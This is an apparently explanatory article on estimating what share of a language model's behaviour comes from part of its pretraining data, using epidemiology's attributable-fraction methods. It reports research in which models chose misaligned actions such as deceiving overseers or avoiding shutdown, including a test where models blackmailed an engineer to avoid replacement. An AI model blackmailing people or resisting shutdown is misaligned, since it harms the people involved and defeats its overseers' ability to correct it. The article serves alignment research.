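# Estimating how much of a language model's behaviour comes from a given part of its pretraining data

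## What it means to blame a behaviour on part of the training data

A large language model acquires its abilities and habits from the text its developer trains it on. When a model behaves badly, people often suspect one part of that text, such as a forum or a genre. Estimating how much of the behaviour that part accounts for is a problem of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to tell causes from associations. Epidemiologists have worked on the medical version since the 1950s, when they began to calculate what share of lung cancer is due to smoking. The counterpart for language models is the share of a behaviour that is due to a *source*, meaning any part of the training text that one can name by its origin, topic or genre.

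Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, gave a model thousands of short scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its overseers or avoiding shutdown. On one large set of these questions, the model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Its training text included a lot of writing about AI systems that misbehave, from science fiction to technical papers on AI safety. Tice and colleagues could estimate how much of the 45% was due to that writing because they had also trained a second model on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. That model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time. Most people who want to make such an estimate have only one model, so they can't make this comparison.

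### From a corpus to an assistant

*Pretraining* is the first and by far the largest stage of building a language model, and the text used for it is called the *pretraining corpus*. Most of a corpus usually comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers filter these pages and add other material. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which relates the design of language models to their performance, sorts the data into general web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing. Developers also set mixture weights, which determine how often training draws on each source, so a source that is tiny in the raw collection can still make up a large share of the text used in training.

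Text enters training as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The procedure is the same for an encyclopaedia entry and a story about a murderous computer, and nothing in it marks one as an example to follow and the other as a warning. Every passage adjusts the same parameters, so nobody can look up the story's contribution in the finished model.

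After pretraining, a model continues whatever text a user supplies, so it may not answer when asked a question. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations, then on pairs of answers with the better one marked, and often by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Post-training uses little data by comparison. Tice and colleagues pretrained on 500 billion tokens, added 50 billion tokens of better-chosen text, and then used about 4 billion tokens of sample conversations, less than 1% of the earlier total. Post-training can still suppress much of what the model learned in pretraining, but it can also fail to, and a behaviour in the finished assistant may come partly from each stage.

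### Blame without a share

The best-known recent attempt to blame a behaviour on part of the training data concerns blackmail. In a test devised by the AI company Anthropic, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and has the means to expose an engineer's affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. A year later, in a post that Euronews (2026) quoted, Anthropic traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web (2026) explained that the test resembled the opening of a familiar kind of story, and that the model, which predicts tokens, continued it the way such stories go.

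*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical account behind the post, is more guarded. The researchers considered several explanations: post-training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, some other part of post-training might have led to bad conduct as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI would act. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the blackmail test has the model act on its own with software tools.

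Several results support these claims. Misconduct was more frequent when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the effects of safety training were tied to the Claude character. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, reports that scaled-down post-training of a smaller model lowered the misalignment rate only slightly, so post-training does not seem to have created the problem. Further training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

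This is decent evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but this is much weaker evidence for that claim. The experiments added other text without removing the science fiction, and reducing a behaviour by adding text doesn't identify what caused it. The added documents reduced blackmail by about 71%, calculated from the published rates, but that figure measures the effect of the new documents. The share due to the old stories could be larger or smaller.

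### What smoking and lung cancer supply

In epidemiology, the *exposure* is contact with the suspected cause, such as smoking, and the *outcome* is the event under study, such as lung cancer. For a language model, the exposure is training on text from the source, in some amount and at some time, and the outcome is the rate of the behaviour on a fixed set of test prompts.

Rosen (2013), in *An Intuitive Approach to Understanding the Attributable Fraction of Disease*, uses figures from a long-running study of British doctors. Lung cancer killed 0.17 per 1,000 men a year among lifelong nonsmokers and 2.33 per 1,000 among those who smoked 15 to 24 cigarettes a day. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the *relative risk*, 13.7. The same division for the two models of Tice and colleagues gives about 1.45. The blackmail rates of 79% to 96% can't be compared with the rate for an unexposed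 model, because all five models presumably trained on web text full of fictional AI villains. They are like lung cancer rates measured only among smokers.

The *attributable fraction* converts a relative risk into a share, the proportion of the outcome that would disappear if the exposure were absent. For Tice and colleagues' questions, it is 14 of the 45 percentage points, a little under a third, though they do not calculate it themselves. When only some people are exposed, epidemiologists use the *population attributable fraction*, the proportion of all cases in the population that would disappear without the exposure. The epidemiologist Morton Levin showed in 1953 how to calculate it from the relative risk and the proportion of people exposed. Health researchers still use the measure, as in *Global cancer burden attributable to tobacco smoking in 2022*.

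Both fractions depend on a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened had the exposure been different. *Unraveling Causality* describes counterfactual thinking as the dominant approach to causes in epidemiology today. The idea was already implicit in the work of Austin Bradford Hill, the statistician behind the first randomised clinical trials. Hill declined to define causation, but *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* points out that the question he called decisive was whether changing a feature of the environment would change how often the bad event occurs.

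A developer who has the corpus and the training code can train a language model again without a given source and see how its behaviour changes. Epidemiologists can't observe how a man who smoked for forty years would have fared without smoking, so they use a group of nonsmokers as a stand-in. Researchers look for stand-ins for retraining too, because it takes so much computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, for models far smaller than the leading ones.

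Stand-ins can mislead. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that genes might incline some people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, in which case, as *Genetic sensitivity analysis* recounts, tobacco was "possibly an entirely imaginary cause". Genes would then be a *confounder*, something that affects both the exposure and the outcome and so distorts the association between them. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, the objection failed because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, as smoking spread, and a population's genes do not change that fast. A 1996 study of identical twins of whom only one smoked also found more cancer in the smokers, but the argument was long over by then.

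Comparisons between training corpora can also be confounded. Suppose someone compared older and newer models and found that those trained on more text about AI blackmailed more often. Newer models also tend to be larger, and their developers post-train them differently. Release date would then be a confounder, like the genes that Fisher suggested might cause both smoking and lung cancer.

### Three kinds of evidence

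The most direct evidence comes from an *ablation*, which means training a model again with the source removed or changed. Researchers can then compare the behaviour of the two models, but they can't tell which documents within the source made the difference, or whether a much larger model would respond in the same way. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a variant that takes less compute, which starts from a saved copy of the partly trained model, changes the next stretch of training text, and reruns only that stretch. They also warn that removing a large set of documents shifts word frequencies and the balance of subjects, so an ablation can change more than was intended.

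*Influence scores* avoid the second training run by using the mathematics of the trained model to estimate how the outcome would change if a given training document had counted for slightly more or less. They therefore measure the sensitivity of one existing model, without observing a model that never had the documents. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* applied the method to a model of 8 billion parameters and a corpus of over 160 billion tokens. The reliability of the scores is less certain. *GRASP* (2026), which proposes its own scoring method, calls them approximations and recommends negative controls, which are checks on cases where there should be no effect. A more serious concern for anyone studying whole sources is that, according to *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), scores for single documents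 are too noisy to identify which regions of a corpus support which abilities.

The easiest evidence to gather is *corpus statistics*. Researchers count how often something occurs in the corpus and check whether the behaviour rises and falls with the count. They don't change the count to see what would happen. Most of this work concerns facts. A model may name Paris as the capital of France more reliably because "Paris" and "France" often occur together, or because facts that people write about often are easier for some other reason. Nadkarni and colleagues designed their reruns partly to test such associations.

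All three normally require the corpus, which outsiders seldom have. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), on what developers disclose about pretraining, lists such basic items as the size of the corpus, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether any third party has access to it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) had to search an open corpus, in place of the secret ones, for documents linked to misaligned behaviour. The direct test, filtering or adding such documents during training, cost more than the researchers could afford, and they present their results as correlational.

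### Who needs the answer

A developer who has found the behaviour can filter out its source, add other text to counter it, or leave the corpus alone and rely on post-training. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the mixture are different counterfactuals, and that an estimate for one does not carry over to another. The difference is large in practice. When Tice and colleagues kept the writing about AI and added invented documents about well-behaved AIs, misaligned choices fell to 9%, far lower than with filtering. Filtering may therefore be the wrong response even when a source accounts for a third of a behaviour.

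Levine (2007), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, made a similar complaint about estimates of the deaths due to obesity, arguing that the fraction of deaths one could prevent has no clear meaning until someone names the intervention. For example, liposuction might reduce obesity, as might diet and exercise, but it would not save the same lives.

Post-training can fix a model's behaviour on a test without fixing it elsewhere. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios resembling the test, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. A developer who sees this has reason to ask how much of the tendency comes from the pretraining data, because fixing one scenario leaves the rest of the tendency in place.

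Copyright holders and auditors also want to trace outputs to texts. *DataDignity* (2026), which offers a tool for this, describes a high-ranking document as evidence of support for an output. It advises against using the ranking to assign legal or causal responsibility, as these users may be tempted to do.

### How far the borrowing has gone

Researchers already use individual causal designs. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, used observational data to estimate the effect of word counts, without retraining. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) used panel data (repeated measurements of the same items over time) to estimate how much of a model's memory of a text comes from training on it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) deals with exposed people rather than exposed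 models, as when a teenager uses a chatbot and the outcome is depression. As of December 2026, no published study appears to report a formal population attributable fraction for a pretraining source.

Climate science took up the idea earlier, and in some ways its situation is closer than medicine's to that of language models. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025) calculates a "fraction of attributable risk" for days of explosive wildfire growth by comparing the estimated probability of such growth under two climates. There is only one Earth, so the second climate has to be modelled. A developer with one finished language model also lacks a second to compare it with, but could pay to train one. Neither has anything quite like Levin's population, in which some people smoke and others do not. A single language model was either trained on the source or not, so anyone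 calculating a population fraction for it must first decide whether the population consists of models, training runs, or perhaps the prompts in the test.

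## Fixing the exposure, the behaviour and the comparison

Anyone estimating a source's share of a behaviour has to decide what counts as one case, define contact with the source, specify what the model would have read instead, and choose how to score the behaviour. The first choice arises because a training run is a single subject that takes in the whole corpus, whereas a study of smoking follows thousands of people, some of whom smoke and some of whom don't. These choices can change the answer a great deal. Depending on how one asks the questions, the experiment by Tice and colleagues gives a share from 12% to 31%, and another experiment gives shares of opposite sign for the same source.

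### What counts as one case

The cleanest unit is the training run. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change *a* to a training recipe ψ as

τ = E[y(*a*) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here y(*a*) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome without it, and E is the average over the random variation that remains when the recipe is fixed. The recipe includes everything the developer controls, such as the data and the size of the model.

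Few people can afford enough runs to take that average. Tice and colleagues had one run on each side of their comparison. They asked each model thousands of questions in eight formats, and their error bars reflect the differences between formats. This is like a drug trial that runs thousands of blood tests on one patient in each group, which gives precise measurements of those two patients but can't show how much two patients on the same drug would differ. They could not afford repeat runs, though they cite work suggesting that training is fairly stable across random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run).

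Treating each test prompt as a case is much cheaper than treating each training run as one. But if a prompt counts as exposed only when the corpus contains documents on its subject, the comparison can badly underestimate the documents' effect, because they can also change behaviour on subjects they don't cover. In the same experiment, the invented documents about well-behaved AIs covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts. The researchers wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook. Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions. A researcher who used the textbook questions as a control group would subtract the second fall from the first and credit the documents with about two percentage points instead of 36.

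Statisticians call this *interference*: the treatment of one unit changes the outcome of another. Vaccination is the usual medical example, because an unvaccinated child is safer among vaccinated classmates. Without interference, the outcome of unit *i* depends only on its own treatment and is written Y_i(a_i). With interference, it depends on every unit's treatment, Y_i(a_1, …, a_n), so a unit has up to 2ⁿ possible outcomes instead of two. Some interference is hard to avoid in a language model because training on any document adjusts the same parameters, but its size is hard to predict. When Tice and colleagues added documents about misbehaving AIs instead, misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on the article questions and stayed at 40% on the textbook ones.

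Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, wanted to run ten experiments in one training run, so they devised a test for interference. They call experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whichever of the others are present. To check this beforehand, they trained a partly trained model briefly on the text for one experiment and measured the outcomes of all ten. They found no sign of interference among the experiments, which together altered 1.8% of the training data. They did find interference when they ran the same check on public benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They advise care when an experiment changes a large part of the corpus or when two experiments target similar behaviours. Both problems are likely to arise in research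 on a whole genre and a broad tendency such as deception.

The same difficulty arises with single documents. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that try to tell whether a given document was in the training data. If researchers retrain the model for each document and decide at random whether to include it, they have a randomised trial. If they randomise every document but train only once, the trial has interference. An outsider with a finished model has an observational study with interference, and the documents known to be in the corpus are typically older than those known to be outside it, so the two groups also differ in topic and style. Even and colleagues deal with interference by assuming that no single training document changes the model very much. That may be reasonable for one web page, but not for a source with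 millions of documents.

A more practical unit is the *batch*, the stretch of text between two saved copies that Nadkarni and colleagues edit and rerun. A run with many saved copies supplies many batches, but they are not independent subjects, because each one acts on a model that all the earlier ones have shaped. The result also measures the effect of removing the source from one stretch of training, when the model may already have learned the behaviour elsewhere. Nadkarni and colleagues select test items on which the model already shows the behaviour, so the starting rate is high by construction. If a researcher selects only the facts a model gets right, for example, accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. Elazar and colleagues used an even smaller unit, counting each combination of a subject, an object, a relation and a sentence pattern as one case.

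Comparing models from different developers is the closest equivalent to comparing smokers with nonsmokers. But there are few large models, and developers often keep the data mix secret. König and colleagues add that the effect of a given change can differ between model families, so an average over many families may be wrong for the model being studied. For most sources, as with the blackmail test, there may be no unexposed models to compare.

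The training run is the right unit for estimating how much of a behaviour is due to a source, and the prompts are repeated measurements on that run. A population attributable fraction makes sense only for a set of runs where some include the source and some don't. For a single model, the plain attributable fraction is the right measure.

### What counts as exposure

*Regression and Causality* (2020) quotes a condition that the statistician Donald Rubin set for causal comparisons, which rules out both interference and hidden versions of the treatment. "Smoking" has hidden versions because it covers both two cigarettes a week and forty a day. "Trained on the forum" does too, because it doesn't specify how much of the training text came from the forum, how often training repeated each post, or whether the posts came early or late.

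The timing of exposure can matter more than the amount. Tice and colleagues added documents about misbehaving AIs in three ways. Spreading about 5.5 billion tokens of them over the whole of training raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. Confining half a billion tokens to roughly the last tenth of training raised it to 67%, and putting the same half billion in a short extra stage at the end raised it to 74%. The documents made up half the text in that extra stage, against 1% in the other two cases, so concentration may account for some of the difference. Even so, a researcher who recorded only the total number of tokens would have concluded that more exposure did less harm. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies the point in a run of 600 billion tokens at which safety data begins, and reports no obvious loss of general ability from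 starting early.

Repetition also has a measurable effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk added the answers to test questions to the training text. Four repetitions raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19 points. Thus 36 times as many repetitions had about 19 times the effect, so the later repetitions seem to have added less than the first few. If behaviours respond to a source in the same way, halving the exposure would remove less than half of the effect.

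Researchers can also define exposure by token rather than by document. Training on a text normally involves both reading it as context and learning to predict it, and they can separate the two. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model while preserving its knowledge of biology. In one version, the model could still read the medical words as context but did not learn to predict them. In another, a placeholder hid the words from the model.

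### When the filter is wrong

To remove a source, a developer first has to find it, usually with a list of words or a trained classifier. A source defined by its origin, such as a forum, is fairly easy to identify by its web address. Topics and genres are harder to identify, and when the source is rare, even a small error rate can produce many mistakes relative to the size of the source.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, 500 of which belong to the source. A filter that catches 80% of the source and wrongly flags 5% of everything else removes 400 source documents and 475 of the 9,500 others. These 875 documents are 8.75% of the corpus, and 54% of them are not from the source. The 100 source documents that remain make up about 1.1% of the filtered corpus, down from 5% before filtering.

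A stricter filter misses less of the source but deletes more of the other documents. If it caught 95% of the source and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, only 25 source documents would remain, but the developer would lose 14% of the corpus, and two-thirds of the deleted documents would not be from the source. Tice and colleagues, who wanted to miss as little as possible, flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data.

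A filter's mistakes are worse in one respect than an epidemiologist's, because they change what the model trains on, whereas wrongly recording a smoker as a nonsmoker has no effect on the smoker's lungs. If the filter misses some source documents, the estimated share will be too small. In the first example, if the behaviour responded in proportion to exposure, it would fall by about four-fifths of the amount it would fall if every source document were removed. It would fall by less if the first few repetitions matter most. Wrongly removing other documents could push the estimate in either direction. For instance, if the filter removed many sober articles about computing, the model may behave differently because it didn't train on them.

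Better filters reduce both errors. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which reduced medical ability by the same amount while harming biology less. Without a better filter, a researcher can at least read random samples of the documents the filter flagged and the documents it passed. The sample of passed documents needs to be large, because in the first example a thousand of them would contain only about eleven from the source.

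### What would have happened instead

Matlin and colleagues write the three counterfactuals they distinguish as formulas, with *f* for the measured outcome and θ for the parameters of the trained model:

- Removing a document *z*: f(θ₋z) − f(θ)
- Reweighting it: ∂f(θ_ε)/∂ε at ε = 0, where the document counts with weight 1 + ε
- Replacing the mixture: f(θ_w′) − f(θ_w), where *w* and *w*′ are the old and new shares of the sources

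The first expression compares the actual model with one trained without the document. The second is a slope, the rate at which the outcome changes as the document's weight increases slightly. Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1, so reversing the sign of the slope predicts the effect of removal, but only if the outcome changes roughly linearly as the weight falls from full to zero. Influence functions rely on this approximation, which is much more plausible for a single document than for a large source.

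The third expression describes most real ablations, including those called deletion. The shares in a mixture must add up to one, so if a source with share *s* is removed and training lasts as long as before, every other share grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Tice and colleagues replaced the removed documents by drawing again from those that had passed the filter, so about 46 billion of their 500 billion pretraining tokens were repeats. They could have shortened the run instead, but then the second model would also have had less training.

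Rewriting source documents can have the opposite effect from removing them. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares 1.7-billion-parameter models whose pretraining data handled unsafe web text in different ways. The researchers measured how often each model complied with harmful requests after safety training and further training on school mathematics. A model pretrained on the raw text complied 38.8% of the time. A model pretrained on only the safest text complied 43.8% of the time, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise dangerous material. When the researchers rewrote moderately unsafe documents in a careful, educational style, the rate fell to 33.6%.

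One can convert these published rates into shares. Unsafe text accounts for −13% of the compliance if the alternative is deleting it, meaning that its presence reduced compliance, and +13% if the alternative is rewriting it. The near symmetry is a coincidence, since the two interventions do not cover exactly the same documents. Neither figure is more correct, because each compares what the developer did with a different alternative.

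Edits also vary in size. Nadkarni and colleagues mention one project that swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in training, and another that discarded 30% of the corpus to break the links between the terms in a set of factual questions. The first edit tests a narrow hypothesis but may be too small to have an effect, while the second removes far more than those links.

The question is also ambiguous about which run it concerns. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the effect of training data on one particular model from what would happen if someone reshuffled the data and trained again, and say that researchers often confuse the two. Text that comes late in training tends to influence a model more, so a document near the end may have made a real difference to this model even though its average effect over many reshuffled runs is tiny. Someone investigating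 an incident or a copyright claim needs to know the effect in the actual run, while a developer planning the next model needs the average. Estimating the average requires several seeds and treats whatever is peculiar to one run as noise. The two effects may be close for a source spread evenly through the corpus, but a single pair of runs can't confirm that.

### How to score the behaviour

A test can record the answer a model chooses or the probability it gives to each answer. Suppose a change in the data lowers the probability of a misaligned answer from 0.55 to 0.45 on one question and from 0.95 to 0.60 on another. If the model always gives its more probable answer, its chosen answers show a complete reversal on the first question and no change on the second. Probabilities show both changes, and they also suit the reweighting expression, which needs an outcome that changes smoothly. A count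 of chosen answers stays flat and then jumps. The rate of chosen answers is closer to what users see, though, so it makes sense to report both measures.

The stage at which one tests the model matters even more. The table gives the rates Tice and colleagues published for the article questions, before post-training and after it with four different instructions. The last column is calculated from those rates.

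| Stage and instruction | Misaligned, full corpus | Misaligned, filtered corpus | Share due to the removed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 44.7% | 30.9% | 31% |
| After, with no description of the model's role | 34.9% | 30.8% | 12% |
| After, "You are an AI assistant" | 41.0% | 31.4% | 23% |
| After, "helpful" added | 40.3% | 32.5% | 19% |
| After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" | 33.5% | 27.7% | 17% |

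The 12% comes from a gap of only four points, not much larger than the variation between wordings. But the share is lower after post-training in every row, so the familiar figure of just under a third applies only to the base model.

Post-training can also change the sign of an effect. Before post-training, the model trained throughout on text about misbehaving AIs behaved worse than the ordinary model, at 51% against 45%. After post-training it behaved better, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress. In *Safety Pretraining*, the model pretrained on raw text complied with 44% of harmful prompts before post-training, and the model with the full set of safety measures complied with 11%. After post-training both rates were close to zero, which left almost no difference to attribute. The difference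 returned when the researchers trained the models further on mathematics, and the raw-text model's compliance nearly quadrupled.

When a test forces a choice between two options, a model that knows nothing and guesses will pick the misaligned one half the time. The risk of lung cancer, by contrast, is low in people who have never smoked, and zero is a natural floor. A score near zero is possible on Tice and colleagues' test, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored below 1% when they told it to be helpful, harmless and honest. But a low score requires knowledge as well as the absence of bad influences, and 45% is only slightly better than guessing.

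How much this matters depends on how often the model guesses. If it guesses on a proportion *g* of the questions and picks the misaligned option on a proportion *m* of the others, its score is *g*/2 + (1 − *g*)*m*. Suppose, for illustration, that both of Tice and colleagues' models guessed on 60% of the questions. Guessing would then add 30 percentage points to each score, leaving 15 points for the model trained on the full corpus and 1 point for the filtered model. The removed text would account for 14 of those 15 points, or 93% of the full-corpus model's misaligned choices that were not guesses. If neither model guessed, the same scores would put that share at 31%.

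Reversing the order of the options helps detect guessing. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50% across the two. The model trained on the full corpus had the strongest bias towards one position, so guessing may account for more of its 45% than of the filtered model's 31%.

Removing a source can also make a model guess more. On tests for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one and closer to chance. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave. More guessing can't explain the main result, because it would have pushed the filtered model up towards 50%, and the model went down to 31%. When the outcome is an ability, a score at chance should count as zero. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored at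 about chance on medical examinations. If a model falls from 40% to 25% on a test with four options, it has lost all the ability the test can measure, although the usual formula would give a share of 38%. Matlin and colleagues add that attribution works poorly for abilities on which a model was near chance to begin with. Open-ended tests such as the blackmail scenario largely avoid the problem, because random guessing is unlikely to produce blackmail.

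### The question in full

A well-posed question specifies the model and its training, the source and how it is identified, what replaces the source and when, the test and its scoring, and whether the answer is for one run or an average over many. Tice and colleagues trained a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested it before post-training on 2,671 two-option article questions, each asked in both orders. For their experiment, the question would be: if random documents from the rest of the corpus replaced every document their filter flags for discussing AI, throughout training, what proportion of the model's misaligned choices on this test would disappear, on average over random seeds? The question covers every flagged document because the experiment removed them all, including harmless ones. Their two runs give an answer of 31%, but don't show how much it would vary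 between seeds.

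## Calculating the share due to one source

For a single model, the calculation needs only the rate at which the model misbehaves and the rate at which it would have misbehaved without the source. It is harder when only some of the units are exposed, as with smokers in a population or test prompts on subjects that a source discusses. Epidemiologists have two formulas for that case, and people often misapply the better-known one and get the wrong answer.

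### The definition

The population attributable fraction is

PAF = (P(Y=1) − P(Y₀=1)) / P(Y=1)

Y is the outcome for a randomly chosen unit, such as a person. It equals 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, so P(Y=1) is the actual proportion of units with the outcome. Y₀ is the outcome the same unit would have had if no unit had been exposed, and P(Y₀=1) is the proportion that would have had the outcome in that case. The numerator is the part of the rate that would disappear without the exposure, and dividing it by the actual rate gives the share.

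Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, express the same quantity in counts as (O − E)/O, where O is the observed number of cases and E is the number expected without the exposure. Their example comes from Richard Doll's early work on smoking. Doll put lung cancer deaths in England and Wales at 11,189 and estimated that 1,875 would have occurred without smoking, so smoking's share was 83%.

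P(Y₀=1) is a counterfactual rate, and it may differ from the rate observed among unexposed units. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (2020) criticises definitions that blur the two, because they would let someone calculate the share of heart disease due to visiting the doctor. People who never see a doctor may well have less heart disease, but stopping doctor visits would not prevent any. Ferguson and O'Connell (2024) say in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* that one can't equate the two rates unless exposure is assigned at random. The same problem arises with language models. A forum on AI safety may discuss certain situations because earlier models misbehaved in them, and a model might misbehave on prompts about those situations even if it had never been trained on the forum.

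The fraction also counts only excess cases. *Conceptual problems in the definition and interpretation of attributable fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) distinguishes these from all the cases to which the exposure contributed.

### Levin's formula and Miettinen's

Suppose that a proportion π of the units is exposed, that unexposed units have the outcome at rate *b*, and that exposure multiplies the rate by RR, the relative risk. Suppose also that the exposed units would have had the same rate *b* without the exposure. The overall rate is then

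(1 − π)*b* + π·RR·*b* = *b*[1 + π(RR − 1)]

Without the exposure it would be *b*. Subtracting *b* from the overall rate and dividing by the overall rate makes *b* cancel, which leaves Levin's formula of 1953:

PAF = π(RR − 1) / [1 + π(RR − 1)]

*A heuristic approach to the formulas for population attributable fraction* (Hanley, 2001) gives an example in which two-fifths of the population is exposed and the relative risk is 1.5. For every 100 cases that would have occurred anyway, the exposure adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20. The share of cases due to the exposure is 20 out of 120, or one-sixth.

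The epidemiologist Olli Miettinen started from the cases instead. Cases among unexposed units would have happened anyway, so none of them count. Among exposed units, RR cases occur for every one that would have happened anyway, so a proportion (RR − 1)/RR of them is excess. If π_c is the proportion of all cases that were exposed, then

PAF = π_c(RR − 1)/RR

In Hanley's example, 60 of the 120 cases are exposed and a third of those are excess, so the excess is again one-sixth of all cases. The two formulas agree because the exposed and unexposed groups differ only in their exposure.

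### When every unit is exposed

A single language model comes from one training run, which included the source, so π and π_c are both 1. Levin's and Miettinen's formulas then both simplify to (RR − 1)/RR. With the relative risk of 1.45 from Tice and colleagues' experiment, this gives the same 31% as before.

The value of π is easy to get wrong. *Issues with incorrect computing of population attributable fraction (PAF)* (Khosravi and Mansournia, 2019) reports such a mistake in a study of coal-fired power stations and lung cancer in 83 countries. The study measured exposure as coal capacity per head, which treats everyone in a country as exposed, so π should have been 1. The study instead used the proportion of the population that was male or female. With a language model, the easy mistake is to enter the source's share of the corpus. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining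 data, and with π = 0.093 Levin's formula gives a share of 4% instead of 31%. But 9.3% is the dose that one model received, and the relative risk already reflects the effect of that dose.

Prevalence does matter when the units are models or prompts. Suppose a quarter of the models in use had trained on the text that Tice and colleagues removed, and that it multiplied the misalignment rate of each by 1.45. If people used all the models equally, the text would account for about 10% of misaligned choices across all of them, but 31% in each model trained on it. A regulator might want the 10% figure, whereas the developer of an affected model needs the 31%.

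The formula (RR − 1)/RR is simple, but the estimate it gives can rest on very little data. To estimate the fraction from observations, Ferguson and O'Connell require that every kind of unit could have gone unexposed, and a single model can't meet that condition. Errors in both rates also affect the share, and Mansournia and Altman say that a valid confidence interval should allow for both. If chance differences between training runs could move each of Tice and colleagues' rates by three percentage points in either direction, the share could be anywhere from 19% to 42%.

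### A worked example with prompts

*Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) compares the formulas on an invented population in which inactive people are more likely to have high blood pressure and more likely to fall ill for other reasons. The same numbers can describe 1,000 test prompts. A prompt is exposed if the source covers its subject, and the contentiousness of the subject is the confounder. The source covers contentious subjects more often than others, and the model misbehaves more on contentious subjects whether or not the source covers them.

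| Prompts | Number | Rate of misbehaviour | Cases | Cases without the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontentious, not covered | 500 | 0.10 | 50 | 50 |
| Uncontentious, covered | 300 | 0.15 | 45 | 30 |
| Contentious, not covered | 50 | 0.20 | 10 | 10 |
| Contentious, covered | 150 | 0.30 | 45 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.15 | 150 | 120 |

To fill in the last column, one applies the rate of each uncovered group to the covered group that is equally contentious. The source then accounts for 30 of the 150 cases, so its true share is 0.20.

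Coverage multiplies the rate by 1.5 among uncontentious prompts (0.15 against 0.10) and also among contentious ones (0.30 against 0.20). This is the *adjusted* relative risk, since it compares like with like. Someone who ignored contentiousness would find 90 cases among 450 covered prompts, a rate of 0.20, and 60 among 550 uncovered ones, a rate of 0.109. The resulting *crude* relative risk is 1.83. The possible calculations are:

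- Levin's formula with the crude relative risk: 0.45 × 0.83 / (1 + 0.45 × 0.83) = 0.273
- Levin's formula with the adjusted relative risk: 0.45 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.45 × 0.5) = 0.184
- Miettinen's formula with the adjusted relative risk: (90/150) × (0.5/1.5) = 0.20

Only Miettinen's formula recovers the true share. Adjusting for the confounder brought Levin's closer but pushed it past the right answer.

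None of these calculations allows for interference between prompts. Suppose that without the source the model would have misbehaved on 8% of all the uncontentious prompts and 16% of all the contentious ones. There would have been 96 cases instead of 150, so the true share would be 36%. Miettinen's formula would still give 20%, because the source also partly affects the uncovered prompts used for comparison. A share calculated from prompts may therefore be far too low when a source shapes general habits, as Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs did. Such a share is more plausible for narrow behaviours, such as repeating a particular false claim.

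### Why Levin's formula fails

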